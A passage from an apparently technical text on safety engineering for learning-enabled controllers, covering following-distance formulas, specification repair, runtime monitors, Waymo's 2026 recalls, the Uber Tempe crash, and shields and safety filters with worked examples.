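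| Minimum gap | 22.8 m | 81.8 m |

A minimum of 25 metres is therefore enough for an automatic controller that responds in a tenth of a second, but far too short for a person who needs 1.5 seconds. The 45-metre gap from the earlier sections allows a response time of 0.64 seconds. That is less than the 0.9 seconds given earlier for a wet road, because RSS also accounts for the car accelerating when the danger begins.

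The minimum gap changes with speed, so a better specification replaces the 25 with the whole formula. A follower that slows by 1 metre per second needs a gap about 5 metres shorter. A car that has fallen below the minimum can therefore meet it again mostly by slowing slightly, without waiting for the distance to grow.

Critics object that the guarantee holds only if the assumed numbers are right. If good tyres let the car ahead brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the follower needs a gap of 34 metres. With only 22.8, it would hit the stopped car at 11.6 m/s, or about 42 km/h. If the road is icy and the follower can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 61 metres. The formula also assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps moving while it brakes, which is false if that vehicle runs into a stationary lorry. For a driver who cuts in 10 metres ahead, the formula specifies only that the follower must then brake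 to restore the gap and that the other driver caused the danger.

Defenders reply that all motorway driving depends on such assumptions, and that RSS only makes them explicit so that engineers and regulators can debate them. Avoiding them altogether would greatly reduce road capacity. If the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, the follower would need a gap of 79 metres even with a response time of 0.1 seconds. Allowing 5 metres for the length of each car, one lane could then carry about 1,300 cars an hour instead of 3,900.

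The reply justifies using a formula, but not any particular numbers. A company that wants its cars to follow closely benefits from assuming that other cars brake gently, so the values need evidence and probably an outside check. The car can also measure its own braking from day to day and lengthen the gap when its brakes weaken. It has no such measurement for the car in front, so the assumption about that car's braking should be more cautious.

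### Safety, liveness and repairing a specification

A specification needs liveness requirements as well as safety requirements, because otherwise a car could keep its gap by staying parked. A safety requirement is that something bad never happens, and a finite recording can prove a breach. A liveness requirement is that something good eventually happens, such as the car reaching its exit. No finite recording can prove a breach of a liveness requirement, because the good thing might still happen later. Restoring the gap within 2 seconds is a safety requirement, because a recording can show whether the car met the deadline. Engineers often add deadlines for this reason.

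Safety and liveness can become incompatible when the world departs from the designer's assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues try to repair the specification while the system is running. They write it in Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), which combines assumptions about the surroundings with guarantees by the controller. Both may include starting conditions, rules for every step, and events that must keep recurring. GR(1) is restrictive, but a program can determine in reasonable time whether any controller could meet all the guarantees and, if so, construct a shield from the answer. For unrestricted temporal logic, the time needed can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

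The original mine-pump specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, one guarantee requires the pump to be on and another requires it to be off, and the behaviour of a shield built on that assumption is undefined. The repair then proceeds in steps:

1. A checker notices that an assumption has failed and pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumption just enough to fit what happened.
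3. A second program tests whether some controller could still meet every guarantee. If so, it builds a new shield.
4. If not, it produces a sequence of events that would defeat any controller. The learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees, and the second program builds a shield from the result.

In the mine, the pump now has to run at high water only if there is no methane. The team also wanted a liveness guarantee that high water always clears eventually. The test in step 3 showed that no controller could guarantee this, because methane might stay forever. The team had to add an assumption that methane-free periods keep recurring, each long enough for pumping. An engineer writing the requirement in English could easily have missed the need for this assumption.

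The adaptive shield met the repaired requirements in every test, while a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees failed when the two hazards coincided. A second test used the Atari submarine game Seaquest, modified so that oxygen ran out twice as fast below a certain level. The repair kept the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen and dropped some of the goals of reaching divers.

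These results are good, but the problems were small. The method needs a world with a limited number of discrete states, and a car's gap and speed do not divide neatly into such states. Repair can also be slow for large specifications, and a car travelling at 30 metres per second cannot pause while a program searches for a new specification. A shield built in advance from the repaired Seaquest specification was just as compliant as the adaptive shield. For failures that engineers can foresee, preparing the alternative beforehand looks like the better choice in a fast loop.

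When the water is high and methane is present, either switching the pump off or letting it run would remove the contradiction, but letting it run could blow up the mine. Logic does not determine which guarantee to give up, so people should rank the guarantees before a program starts to weaken any of them.

### Waymo's closed lanes and hand signals

Waymo's 2026 recalls are examples of failures that result from missing or badly expressed requirements. Waymo's driving software relies partly on learned models, but the company has not attributed these failures specifically to them.

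NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where work was under way. Waymo said the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is a ranking error like the one in the crate example. By 29 June, all 3,871 recalled vehicles had new software that recognised construction zones better, ranked them higher and slowed the car when it might be inside one.

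The remedy failed that autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that, according to the new recall documents, cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Waymo filed this second recall, 26E086, on 19 November for all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. It had no final remedy yet and kept its cars off freeways in the meantime.

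None of the eleven events caused a collision or an injury. All of them would have satisfied a specification that consisted only of "do not hit anything", even though people may have been working in those lanes. Waymo describes the defect, in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), as one where a car may enter a closed lane and continue driving in it. As with the following gap, the specification needs one requirement that keeps the car out of closed lanes and another that defines what the car must do, and how soon, if it is in one.

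California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips in its other markets. The regulator had in effect narrowed the operating domain itself. The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

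In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were running a traffic break, weaving slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that driving is as much a social activity as a matter of rules, and that companies will have to solve such cases as they arise. No list of rules will cover them all, but a general rule against overtaking an emergency vehicle that is moving across lanes with its lights on would have helped here. For situations that no rule covers, the specification can set a default, such as slowing down and staying behind anything the car cannot interpret. This delays the trip when the obstacle is harmless, and too much slowing is itself a hazard on a freeway.

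The recall over hand signals followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The Waymo vehicle had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall, Claims Journal reports.

A rule tied to what the cameras see at each moment would produce this kind of failure:

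G (stop signal visible → car stationary).

When a van passes in front of the officer, the signal is no longer visible and the rule no longer holds the car. Signal temporal logic has another operator, U or "until", which expresses what the officer means:

G (stop signal seen → (car stationary U officer releases car)).

Under the new formula, the officer's instruction to stop still applies after the car loses sight of the officer. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault similar to the one this corrects, in which cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. However, an officer may walk away without waving the car on, which would leave it waiting forever, so the designer has to define another form of release. For example, after 30 seconds without a view of the officer, the car could ask a remote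 assistant whether the junction has returned to normal, and stay where it is until it gets an answer.

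## Monitoring the controller while it runs

A runtime monitor can check whether the plant's behaviour meets the specification, whether the network's inputs resemble its training data, and whether the plant responds as the engineers assumed. In the car, the monitor would watch the gap, look for camera and radar readings unlike those in training, and compare the braking the controller commands with the braking it gets.

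Monitoring the gap detects when it is too short, whatever the cause, but sometimes too late to help. Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs and weak brakes can give earlier warning, but these problems don't always lead to harm, so some alarms may be unnecessary.

Designers often combine these checks. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an aircraft that steered along a taxiway using a neural network to find the centre line in camera images. Satellite positioning, conventional image processing and inertial sensors each gave a separate estimate of the aircraft's distance from the line, and another monitor checked whether the images resembled the training data. The team deliberately trained one network on morning images only and ran it in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. A monitor adds little if it is no easier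 to verify than the network, and Cofer asked whether engineers can always build one that is.

### Checking the specification live

One requirement for the car is that whenever the gap falls below 25 metres, it must be back within 2 seconds. Someone checking a recording can look ahead to see whether the gap recovered. A live monitor has to keep each moment open until the answer is in:

1. At each reading, compute gap − 25.
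2. Open a case for this moment, with that number as its best value so far.
3. In every case still open, replace the best value if the new number is larger.
4. When a case is 2 seconds old, close it. If its best value is still negative, raise an alarm.

In the invented recording from the previous section, the gap is 22 metres at 2 seconds, 24 at 3 seconds and 27 at 4 seconds. The case opened at 2 seconds starts with a value of −3, rises to −1 and closes with a value of 2, so the car met the requirement just in time. If the gap had stayed at 24 metres, the alarm would have come at 4 seconds, 2 seconds after the gap became too short.

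The monitor can detect a violation of the simpler requirement, that the gap is always at least 25 metres, as soon as it happens, but not before. To warn earlier, the monitor has to apply the formula to a predicted gap. If the gap is 40 metres and shrinking by 10 metres a second, it will reach 25 metres in 1.5 seconds, so a monitor that predicts the gap 2 seconds ahead can raise the alarm now.

Another option is to check whether the fallback controller could still recover from the current state. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) did this for a balancing pendulum in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. For a rover, whose dangers are harder to express in equations, they used simple limits based on speed and distance from obstacles.

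Rules about closed lanes or school buses are harder to monitor because no sensor measures them directly. Large models that interpret images can judge such scenes, but *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically take 200 to 800 milliseconds or more per frame. The team therefore had a large model label one frame in ten of their training data and trained a small classifier on the labels. In simulated traffic with emergency vehicles, road works and school buses, the classifier ran ten times a second and was about as accurate as the large model.

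### Checking whether the inputs look familiar

A network trained on dry roads in daylight still produces a command in fog at night, and the command may look normal. Out-of-distribution detection gives each input a score for how much it differs from the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A classic score is the Mahalanobis distance:

1. From normal drives, compute each input's average, its standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) and how strongly the inputs vary together.
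2. During operation, express each reading as a number of standard deviations above or below its average.
3. Combine the readings. For two inputs at x and y standard deviations, with correlation r, the score is (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²).
4. Compare the score with a threshold, such as the value that 99.9% of readings from other normal drives stay below.

Suppose that speed and gap have a correlation of 0.8, because drivers leave more room at higher speeds, and that the alarm threshold is 14. A car with a speed and gap both two standard deviations above average scores 4.4. At the same speed with a gap two standard deviations below average, it scores 40 and triggers the alarm, because the combination is rare even though each reading is unremarkable by itself.

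In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander flown by a neural network. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights, then tested it on 20 flights with each of nine kinds of fault. Their main measure was how often a reading after the fault scored higher than a normal reading from the same part of a flight, where guessing would give 50%.

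The best detector for noisy sensors reached 99.9%, but the best for delayed sensor readings reached only 70%, because the delayed values could also occur in a normal flight. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 65% over all nine faults. One detector appeared to reach 90% when readings from before and after the fault were compared, but its score also rose late in normal flights. It reached 54% when the comparison used normal readings from the same part of the flight. A detector's result is therefore hard to judge without knowing which normal readings were used.

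### Checking whether the plant responds as modelled

If the controller commands braking of 4 m/s² and the car slows at only 3, something has changed, perhaps the brakes, the load or the road. One difference could be noise, so monitors often add the differences up. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, works as follows:

1. Predict the response to the command and measure the actual response.
2. Take the size of the difference and subtract its normal average and a small allowance for noise.
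3. Add the result to a running total, but never let the total fall below zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the normal difference is 0.2 m/s², the allowance is 0.3, the threshold is 2, and the monitor checks ten times a second. Brakes that are 1 m/s² too weak add 0.5 to the running total at each check and trigger the alarm after 0.4 seconds. A single false reading of 2 m/s² adds 1.5, which the next five normal readings cancel.

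This method tests only what the car is doing at the time, so gentle braking on a wet road does not show whether the car could brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency.

The best detector overall in Mittag and colleagues' comparison also used predictions. Several networks predicted the lander's next state from its present state and the command, and the detector used the smallest of their prediction errors as its score. It averaged 87% but was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, taking an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334. The team had set the detector's threshold at the highest score seen in normal validation data, so few faults exceeded it quickly. A detector based on recent averages and trends reached 84% and took 49 steps. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a more elaborate score, which compared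 predictions forwards and backwards in time, and found no added benefit.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a threshold that a stated share of future cases, called the coverage, should stay within. Suppose the car predicts what its gap will be one second later. Engineers take 99 past drives that were not used to build the predictor and record the largest overestimate of the gap in each drive. They set the threshold at the 95th smallest of these 99 errors, say 1.8 metres.

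If nothing distinguishes a new drive from the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. The monitor therefore subtracts 1.8 metres from every predicted gap and raises an alarm if the result is below 25 metres. The gap will fall below 25 metres without a warning in at most 5% of drives. This bound holds however the errors are distributed and however good the predictor is, although a poor predictor leads to a large margin and many alarms.

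This procedure limits missed hazards. To limit false alarms instead, engineers can apply it to out-of-distribution scores from normal drives. Either way, very small error rates require a lot of data. For example, a limit of 1 error in 100,000 drives requires at least 99,999 past drives.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 drives and the new one is equally likely. If the 99 drives took place in summer and the new one is in snow, they are not exchangeable, and the margin of 1.8 metres might cover only 70% of drives instead of the stated 95%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a new control policy can also change the errors, so a software update may invalidate the threshold even if the weather stays the same.

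*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two kinds of repair. Engineers can give more weight to past data that resembles the new conditions, but this requires estimating how much more common each situation has become, which is difficult with many sensors. They can also adjust the threshold as errors appear, but this helps only after some have happened.

Beirami and Islam (2026) tested the method in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* on a network controlling the throttle of a simulated F-16. The aircraft had to hold its airspeed close to a target at the end of each flight. A simple model predicted the airspeed, conformal prediction supplied a margin of error, and the system changed the throttle if the worst case within that margin would break the requirement. In the hardest case, with a different aerodynamic model, noise, delays and a sudden change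 of target, the system met the requirement in 95% of flights. A simpler filter that limited sudden throttle changes met it in 75%, and the network alone in 60%.

These figures are encouraging, but each comes from only 20 flights, so 95% means 19 successes. The team calibrated the margin on normal flights, with a coverage of 70%. The hardest case differed from those flights, so the standard guarantee does not cover its measured result. The extra caution also slowed the response. After a change of target in normal conditions, the airspeed took 6.3 seconds to settle instead of 2.3.

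### What false alarms cost

A monitor that rarely raises a false alarm on any single check can still raise many in a day. Suppose it makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in 1 check out of 100,000. It makes 36,000 checks an hour, so it averages 0.36 false alarms an hour. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would have 3,600 false alarms a day.

If a real hazard occurs once in 10,000 hours of driving, the fleet encounters one a day. Even if the monitor detects every hazard, only about one alarm in 3,600 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 360 million checks.

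A monitor set to raise few false alarms can miss many of the events it is meant to detect. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) used data from real roads to try to predict when drivers would take over from automation. Its monitor detected 33% of takeovers, and only 20% at least a second early, when it raised false alarms in 2.3% of the ordinary stretches of driving tested. A looser threshold detected 57% of takeovers, with false alarms in 10% of stretches. The false-alarm rates are per stretch, so they do not convert directly into alarms per hour.

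The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If every alarm makes the car brake hard, and one needless hard stop in 3,600 leads to a rear-end crash, the monitor causes as many crashes as it could prevent. If an alarm only adds a few metres to the following distance, fewer than four false alarms per car per day hardly matter. When alarms go to a person, that person also learns to ignore them if false ones are frequent.

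*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off on simulated robot arms by saving the simulation's state at many points and replaying it with different responses. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 had any point from which the robot was likely to succeed by carrying on. A scripted recovery raised this to 34, so in nearly half the failures neither response would probably have saved the attempt, however early the alarm. When the only response was to stop and start again, even a detector that caught every failure wasted more time than it saved once it raised false alarms in more than 2.0 to 3.3% of successful attempts. One monitor tuned for 5% false alarms wasted more time overall than never intervening. These results apply to robots whose failures waste time. More false alarms can be justified when a monitor prevents deaths, provided that its response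 does not endanger anyone.

### What waiting for confirmation costs

A car can reduce false alarms by reacting only after three alarms in a row. This would almost eliminate them if they were independent, but a reflection from a road sign lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so one false reading can continue into the next. If half of all false readings do, about 900 false alarms a day remain.

The two extra readings take 0.2 seconds, which increases the minimum gap even though sensing and braking delays leave 1.2 seconds of the time budget in the car example. Under the formula in the previous section, a response time of 0.1 seconds requires a gap of 22.8 metres, and 0.3 seconds requires 30.9 metres. Waiting a full second would raise the response time to 1.1 seconds and the gap to 64 metres. A designer who wants confirmation therefore has to set a longer following distance in advance.

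Cheng and colleagues used hysteresis to keep small fluctuations in the safety score from switching their classifier's warning on and off. The warning starts when the score falls below a lower threshold and stops only when it rises above an upper one.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, instead accumulate evidence over a whole run. Their monitor follows a learned danger score, which is at least 1 in every unsafe state and should not rise on average if the plant behaves as expected. The evidence starts at 1. At each check, the monitor multiplies it by 1 + λ × (the rise in the score), where λ sets the sensitivity and must be small enough that the evidence never becomes negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/α. If the score is still valid, the chance of any false alarm during the run is at most α, however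 many checks there are.

With λ = 10 and a score that rises by 0.03 every tenth of a second, the evidence grows by 30% per check. For α = 5%, it has to reach 20, which takes 12 checks, or 1.2 seconds. But 5% per run could still mean 50 false alarms a day in a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each make one run. Reducing that to one a day requires the evidence to reach 1,000, which takes 2.7 seconds, longer than the car's whole time budget. Cao and colleagues' method can also favour early alarms, but this raises the limit on false ones. The calculation itself added only 0.43 milliseconds per step in a test on a learned robot policy.

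### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 44 mph (20 metres per second), the car had ample room to stop.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
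|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
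| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Every time the system changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. Uber had also not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk.

The changing classifications were themselves a warning. A monitor that treated any large object with an unstable classification as a possible obstacle could have begun slowing the car more than three seconds before impact. If the object had been harmless, the car would have lost a few seconds.

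The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second because the company was concerned that false alarms would cause extreme and needless manoeuvres. During that second, the system was supposed to verify the hazard or find another path, or the safety driver was to take over, but the system did not alert her.

When the delay ended, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit her at about 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the system's maximum of 7 m/s² for the last 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, and within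 that limit the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber had disabled it in automated mode. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds earlier than Uber's system detected the emergency. Volvo's system braked without waiting for confirmation, and slowing the car gave her time to get clear.

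Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond. It also noted that people are very poor at watching for failures in automation, especially when they are rare. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and supervisors rarely reviewed the videos from inside the cars.

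Uber's engineers had designed the rules that discarded the object's history and delayed the braking, whatever part machine learning played in the changing classifications. After the crash, Uber changed both rules. It also let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a collision, and moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact.

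## Blocking or correcting unsafe actions

A shield, also called a safety filter, checks each command on its way from the policy to the plant and replaces the unsafe ones.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a conventional system of this kind saved a student pilot who passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its ground-collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A shield can override a neural network in the same way that this system overrode the pilot, because it needs only the state of the plant and the command as inputs. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the shield again each time they retrain the network.

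It is hard to work out which commands are unsafe. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash. A shield has to act before the car gets into such a state, so its designer needs to know the safe set, which contains the states from which some available action can still avoid harm for ever.

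### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, compute a shield by solving a game between the controller and its surroundings. The controller chooses actions, the surroundings produce the worst outcomes the model allows, and the controller loses if the plant ever enters an unsafe state. The shield permits only actions after which the controller can still win, whatever the surroundings do.

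Take an invented tank with levels from 0 to 10. It runs dry at 0 and overflows at 10, so both are unsafe. At each step, the controller either opens a valve, which raises the level by 1 or 2, or closes it, which lowers the level by 1 or 2. A program finds the safe set as follows:

1. Start with every level that is not itself unsafe, which means 1 to 9.
2. Forbid every action that could take the tank out of this set. Opening at 8 or 9 could reach 10, and closing at 1 or 2 could reach 0.
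3. Remove any level that has no permitted action left.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Every level from 1 to 9 still has a permitted action, so the program stops after one round. The shield forbids opening at levels 8 and 9 and closing at levels 1 and 2, and allows any action at levels 3 to 7.

Step 3 matters when the controller cannot prevent an overflow from some levels. Suppose the valve jams open whenever the level reaches 9. The tank will then overflow whatever the controller does, so the program removes level 9. In the next round it also forbids opening the valve at 7, because that could lead to 9.

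Engineers can place the shield before the network, where it lists the actions the network may choose from, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. The effort needed to compute the shield depends on the specification and the model of the plant, not on the size of the network. The model can be coarse, provided it includes everything the real plant might do.

### Commands that take effect late

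Now suppose each command takes effect one step late. The level is 6 and an opening is already on its way, which will raise the level to 7 or 8. A second opening could then take it from 8 to 10, so the shield must forbid it. For the same reason, it must forbid a second closing from 4. The full list of permitted commands is:

| Command already on its way | Opening permitted at | Closing permitted at |
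|---|---|---|
| Opening | 1 to 5 | 2 to 7 |
| Closing | 3 to 8 | 5 to 9 |

At level 6, a command to open is safe if the last command, which has yet to take effect, was to close, but unsafe if it was to open. The shield therefore has to store the last command as well as read the level.

Late measurements cause the same problem, because the controller must choose its next action before seeing the effect of earlier ones. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues computed shields for this case and tested them in a driving simulator (*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, 2023). In one test, a deliberately reckless automated driver approached a junction at the same time as another car. The shield's model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking as a safety margin.

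Computing the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one half-second step, 48 seconds for two steps and 167 seconds for three. This computation happens before the car drives, so it doesn't use the time budget. The shield prevented a collision in every scenario tested, but it braked earlier when delays were longer. The shield also switched on and off several times in one approach, because the worst case it had prepared for often did not happen.

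### Shields that accept a small risk

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that lets the designer set a threshold for how much risk a shield tolerates. When every action carries some risk, a shield that tolerated none would have to forbid them all. TempestPy computes the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield forbids actions whose risk is above the threshold.

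They trained networks to cross a small grid with slippery tiles next to lava, where the agent had a 10% chance of slipping sideways. With thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents fell into the lava only a few times during training. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable score but kept falling in. In a second grid, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. A shield with a threshold of zero let it learn the task quickly, whereas the unshielded agent never learned to avoid capture. Each result is an average of five training runs.

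TempestPy makes shields easier to use, but its examples are toy problems. The software lists every state separately, which restricts it to small models. It builds the model automatically for its own grid worlds, but an engineer still has to write one for other controlled systems.

Limiting the risk of each action also does not limit the total risk. Suppose opening the tank's valve has a 1% chance of raising the level by 2. Opening it at level 8 then has a 1% risk of overflow, so a shield with a 1% threshold permits it every time. A network that does this 100 times has a 63% chance of causing at least one overflow. Before choosing the threshold, the designer therefore needs to know how often the network will take such risks.

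### Control barrier functions for the following car

A car's gap and speed vary continuously, so a program can't list every state. A control barrier function is a formula, h, that is positive inside the chosen safe set and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as the edge gets closer. For the following car, take

h = gap − 1.8 × speed,

which keeps the car at least 1.8 seconds of travel behind the one in front. With a rate constant of 0.5 per second, the filter requires

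rate of change of h ≥ −0.5 × h.

Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind a car travelling at 25 m/s.

1. The present value of h is 60 − 1.8 × 30 = 6.
2. The gap shrinks by 5 metres per second, and an acceleration of a reduces h by a further 1.8a per second. The rate of change is therefore −5 − 1.8a.
3. The filter lets h fall by at most 0.5 × 6 = 3 per second, so −5 − 1.8a ≥ −3. The acceleration can be at most −1.1 m/s².

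If the network commands braking at 2 m/s², the filter lets the command through. If it commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², the filter instead brakes at 1.1 m/s², the closest permitted command. With several controls, such as steering and brakes, the filter finds the closest permitted combination by solving a small optimisation problem in each cycle.

Applying a barrier function takes little computation, but finding a valid one is difficult. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, note that no general method works for complex systems. Even the simple formula above can require more braking than the car can deliver. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 54 metres behind one travelling at 15 m/s, h is zero and the filter requires braking at 15 / 1.8 = 8.3 m/s². On a wet road where the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², no available command satisfies the filter. When h is zero on that road,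 the formula works only if the car is closing at 10.8 m/s or less.

### Hamilton-Jacobi safe sets

Hamilton-Jacobi analysis computes the largest possible safe set, so the designer does not have to guess a formula for it. It gives each state a value, which in the car example is the smallest gap that would occur if the following car responded as well as possible while the car in front behaved as badly as possible.

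1. Divide the gap and the two speeds into a grid of cells, and give each cell its present gap as a starting value.
2. For each cell, find the command whose worst outcome leads to the highest value. Set the cell's value to that number or to the present gap, whichever is smaller.
3. Repeat step 2 until the values stop changing. The cells with a value of zero or more are the safe set.

For two cars in one lane, a person can check the answer by hand. If the follower can brake at 6 m/s² and the lead car at 8 m/s², the follower needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s. A lead car 54 metres ahead, travelling at 15 m/s, can stop in 14 metres, which leaves the follower only 68 metres. The follower is 7 metres short, so avoiding a crash is no longer guaranteed, even though the barrier function above classifies this state as safe.

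If the lead car is travelling at 30 m/s instead, it needs 56 metres to stop, and the follower has 54 + 56 − 75 = 35 metres to spare. A filter based on this safe set would let the network close the gap to 19 metres and would then brake fully. The filter interferes as little as possible, but the ride is uncomfortable. If the network keeps closing the gap, control can switch rapidly between the network and full braking, which engineers call chatter. As a remedy, Hsu and colleagues describe using the computed value as a barrier function, so that braking starts earlier and builds up smoothly.

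The main drawback is the amount of computation required. With 100 divisions per variable, a grid over the three variables here has a million cells, and a grid over six would have a trillion. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six continuous variables. This example would have seven if it also included the car's position in the lane, its heading, and the gap and speed of one more vehicle.

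### Predictive filters

A predictive filter checks each command by simulation, which avoids computing the whole safe set. In each cycle, it simulates the car carrying out the network's command and then making a known safe manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop. If the simulation ends safely, the filter passes the command on. Otherwise, it starts the manoeuvre it found to be safe in the previous cycle. As long as the car starts with a safe manoeuvre available and the simulation's model is accurate, it will always have one.

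In the earlier example, the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 60 metres behind one at 25 m/s. Suppose the network commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second. In the worst case, the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after 39 metres, so the follower has 99 metres available. It covers 3 metres during the command and needs another 76 to stop from its new speed of 30.2 m/s. This leaves 20 metres, so the filter permits the acceleration. The barrier function required braking at 1.1 m/s² in the same state because it enforces a comfortable distance, while this predictive filter only prevents a collision.

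The network's freedom depends on the manoeuvre. If engineers trusted the car to brake at only 3 m/s², it would need 152 metres to stop, and the filter would reject the command. The simulation also has to finish within the control cycle. This is harder if the plant may respond in several ways, because the filter has to account for the whole range of possible outcomes. Some versions search for a new manoeuvre in every cycle, which takes even more computing time.

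### Learned filters

Engineers can train a second network to estimate the Hamilton-Jacobi value for plants with many variables, or for controllers that work from camera images. Its estimates are not guaranteed to be correct, and they tend to be worst in situations that were rare in training.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, try to correct the errors during operation. Their filter estimates how safe a command is, makes a new estimate one step later, and records how much the first overestimated safety. It uses these errors to set a safety margin, through a variant of the conformal prediction described in the previous section. If a command's estimate minus the margin is too low, a learned safe policy chooses the action for that step.

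The filter also adjusts how cautious it is. In the first experiment, the target was for 20% of estimates to be wrong by more than the margin. Each such error raised the caution setting four times as much as each success lowered it, so the changes cancel out when there is one such error for every four successes.

In the first experiment, a simulated car had to steer past two obstacles, with 16 runs for each condition. In the second, a car with more complex dynamics had to avoid fixed and movable obstacles, with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives averages per run, and its last two rows use the adaptive filter's strictest setting.

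| | No filter | Fixed threshold | Adaptive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car, conditions as in training: unsafe steps out of about 600 | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| First car, speed and steering disturbed: unsafe steps | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Second car: unsafe steps out of 1,000 | 287 | 140 | 20 |
| Second car: goals reached | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

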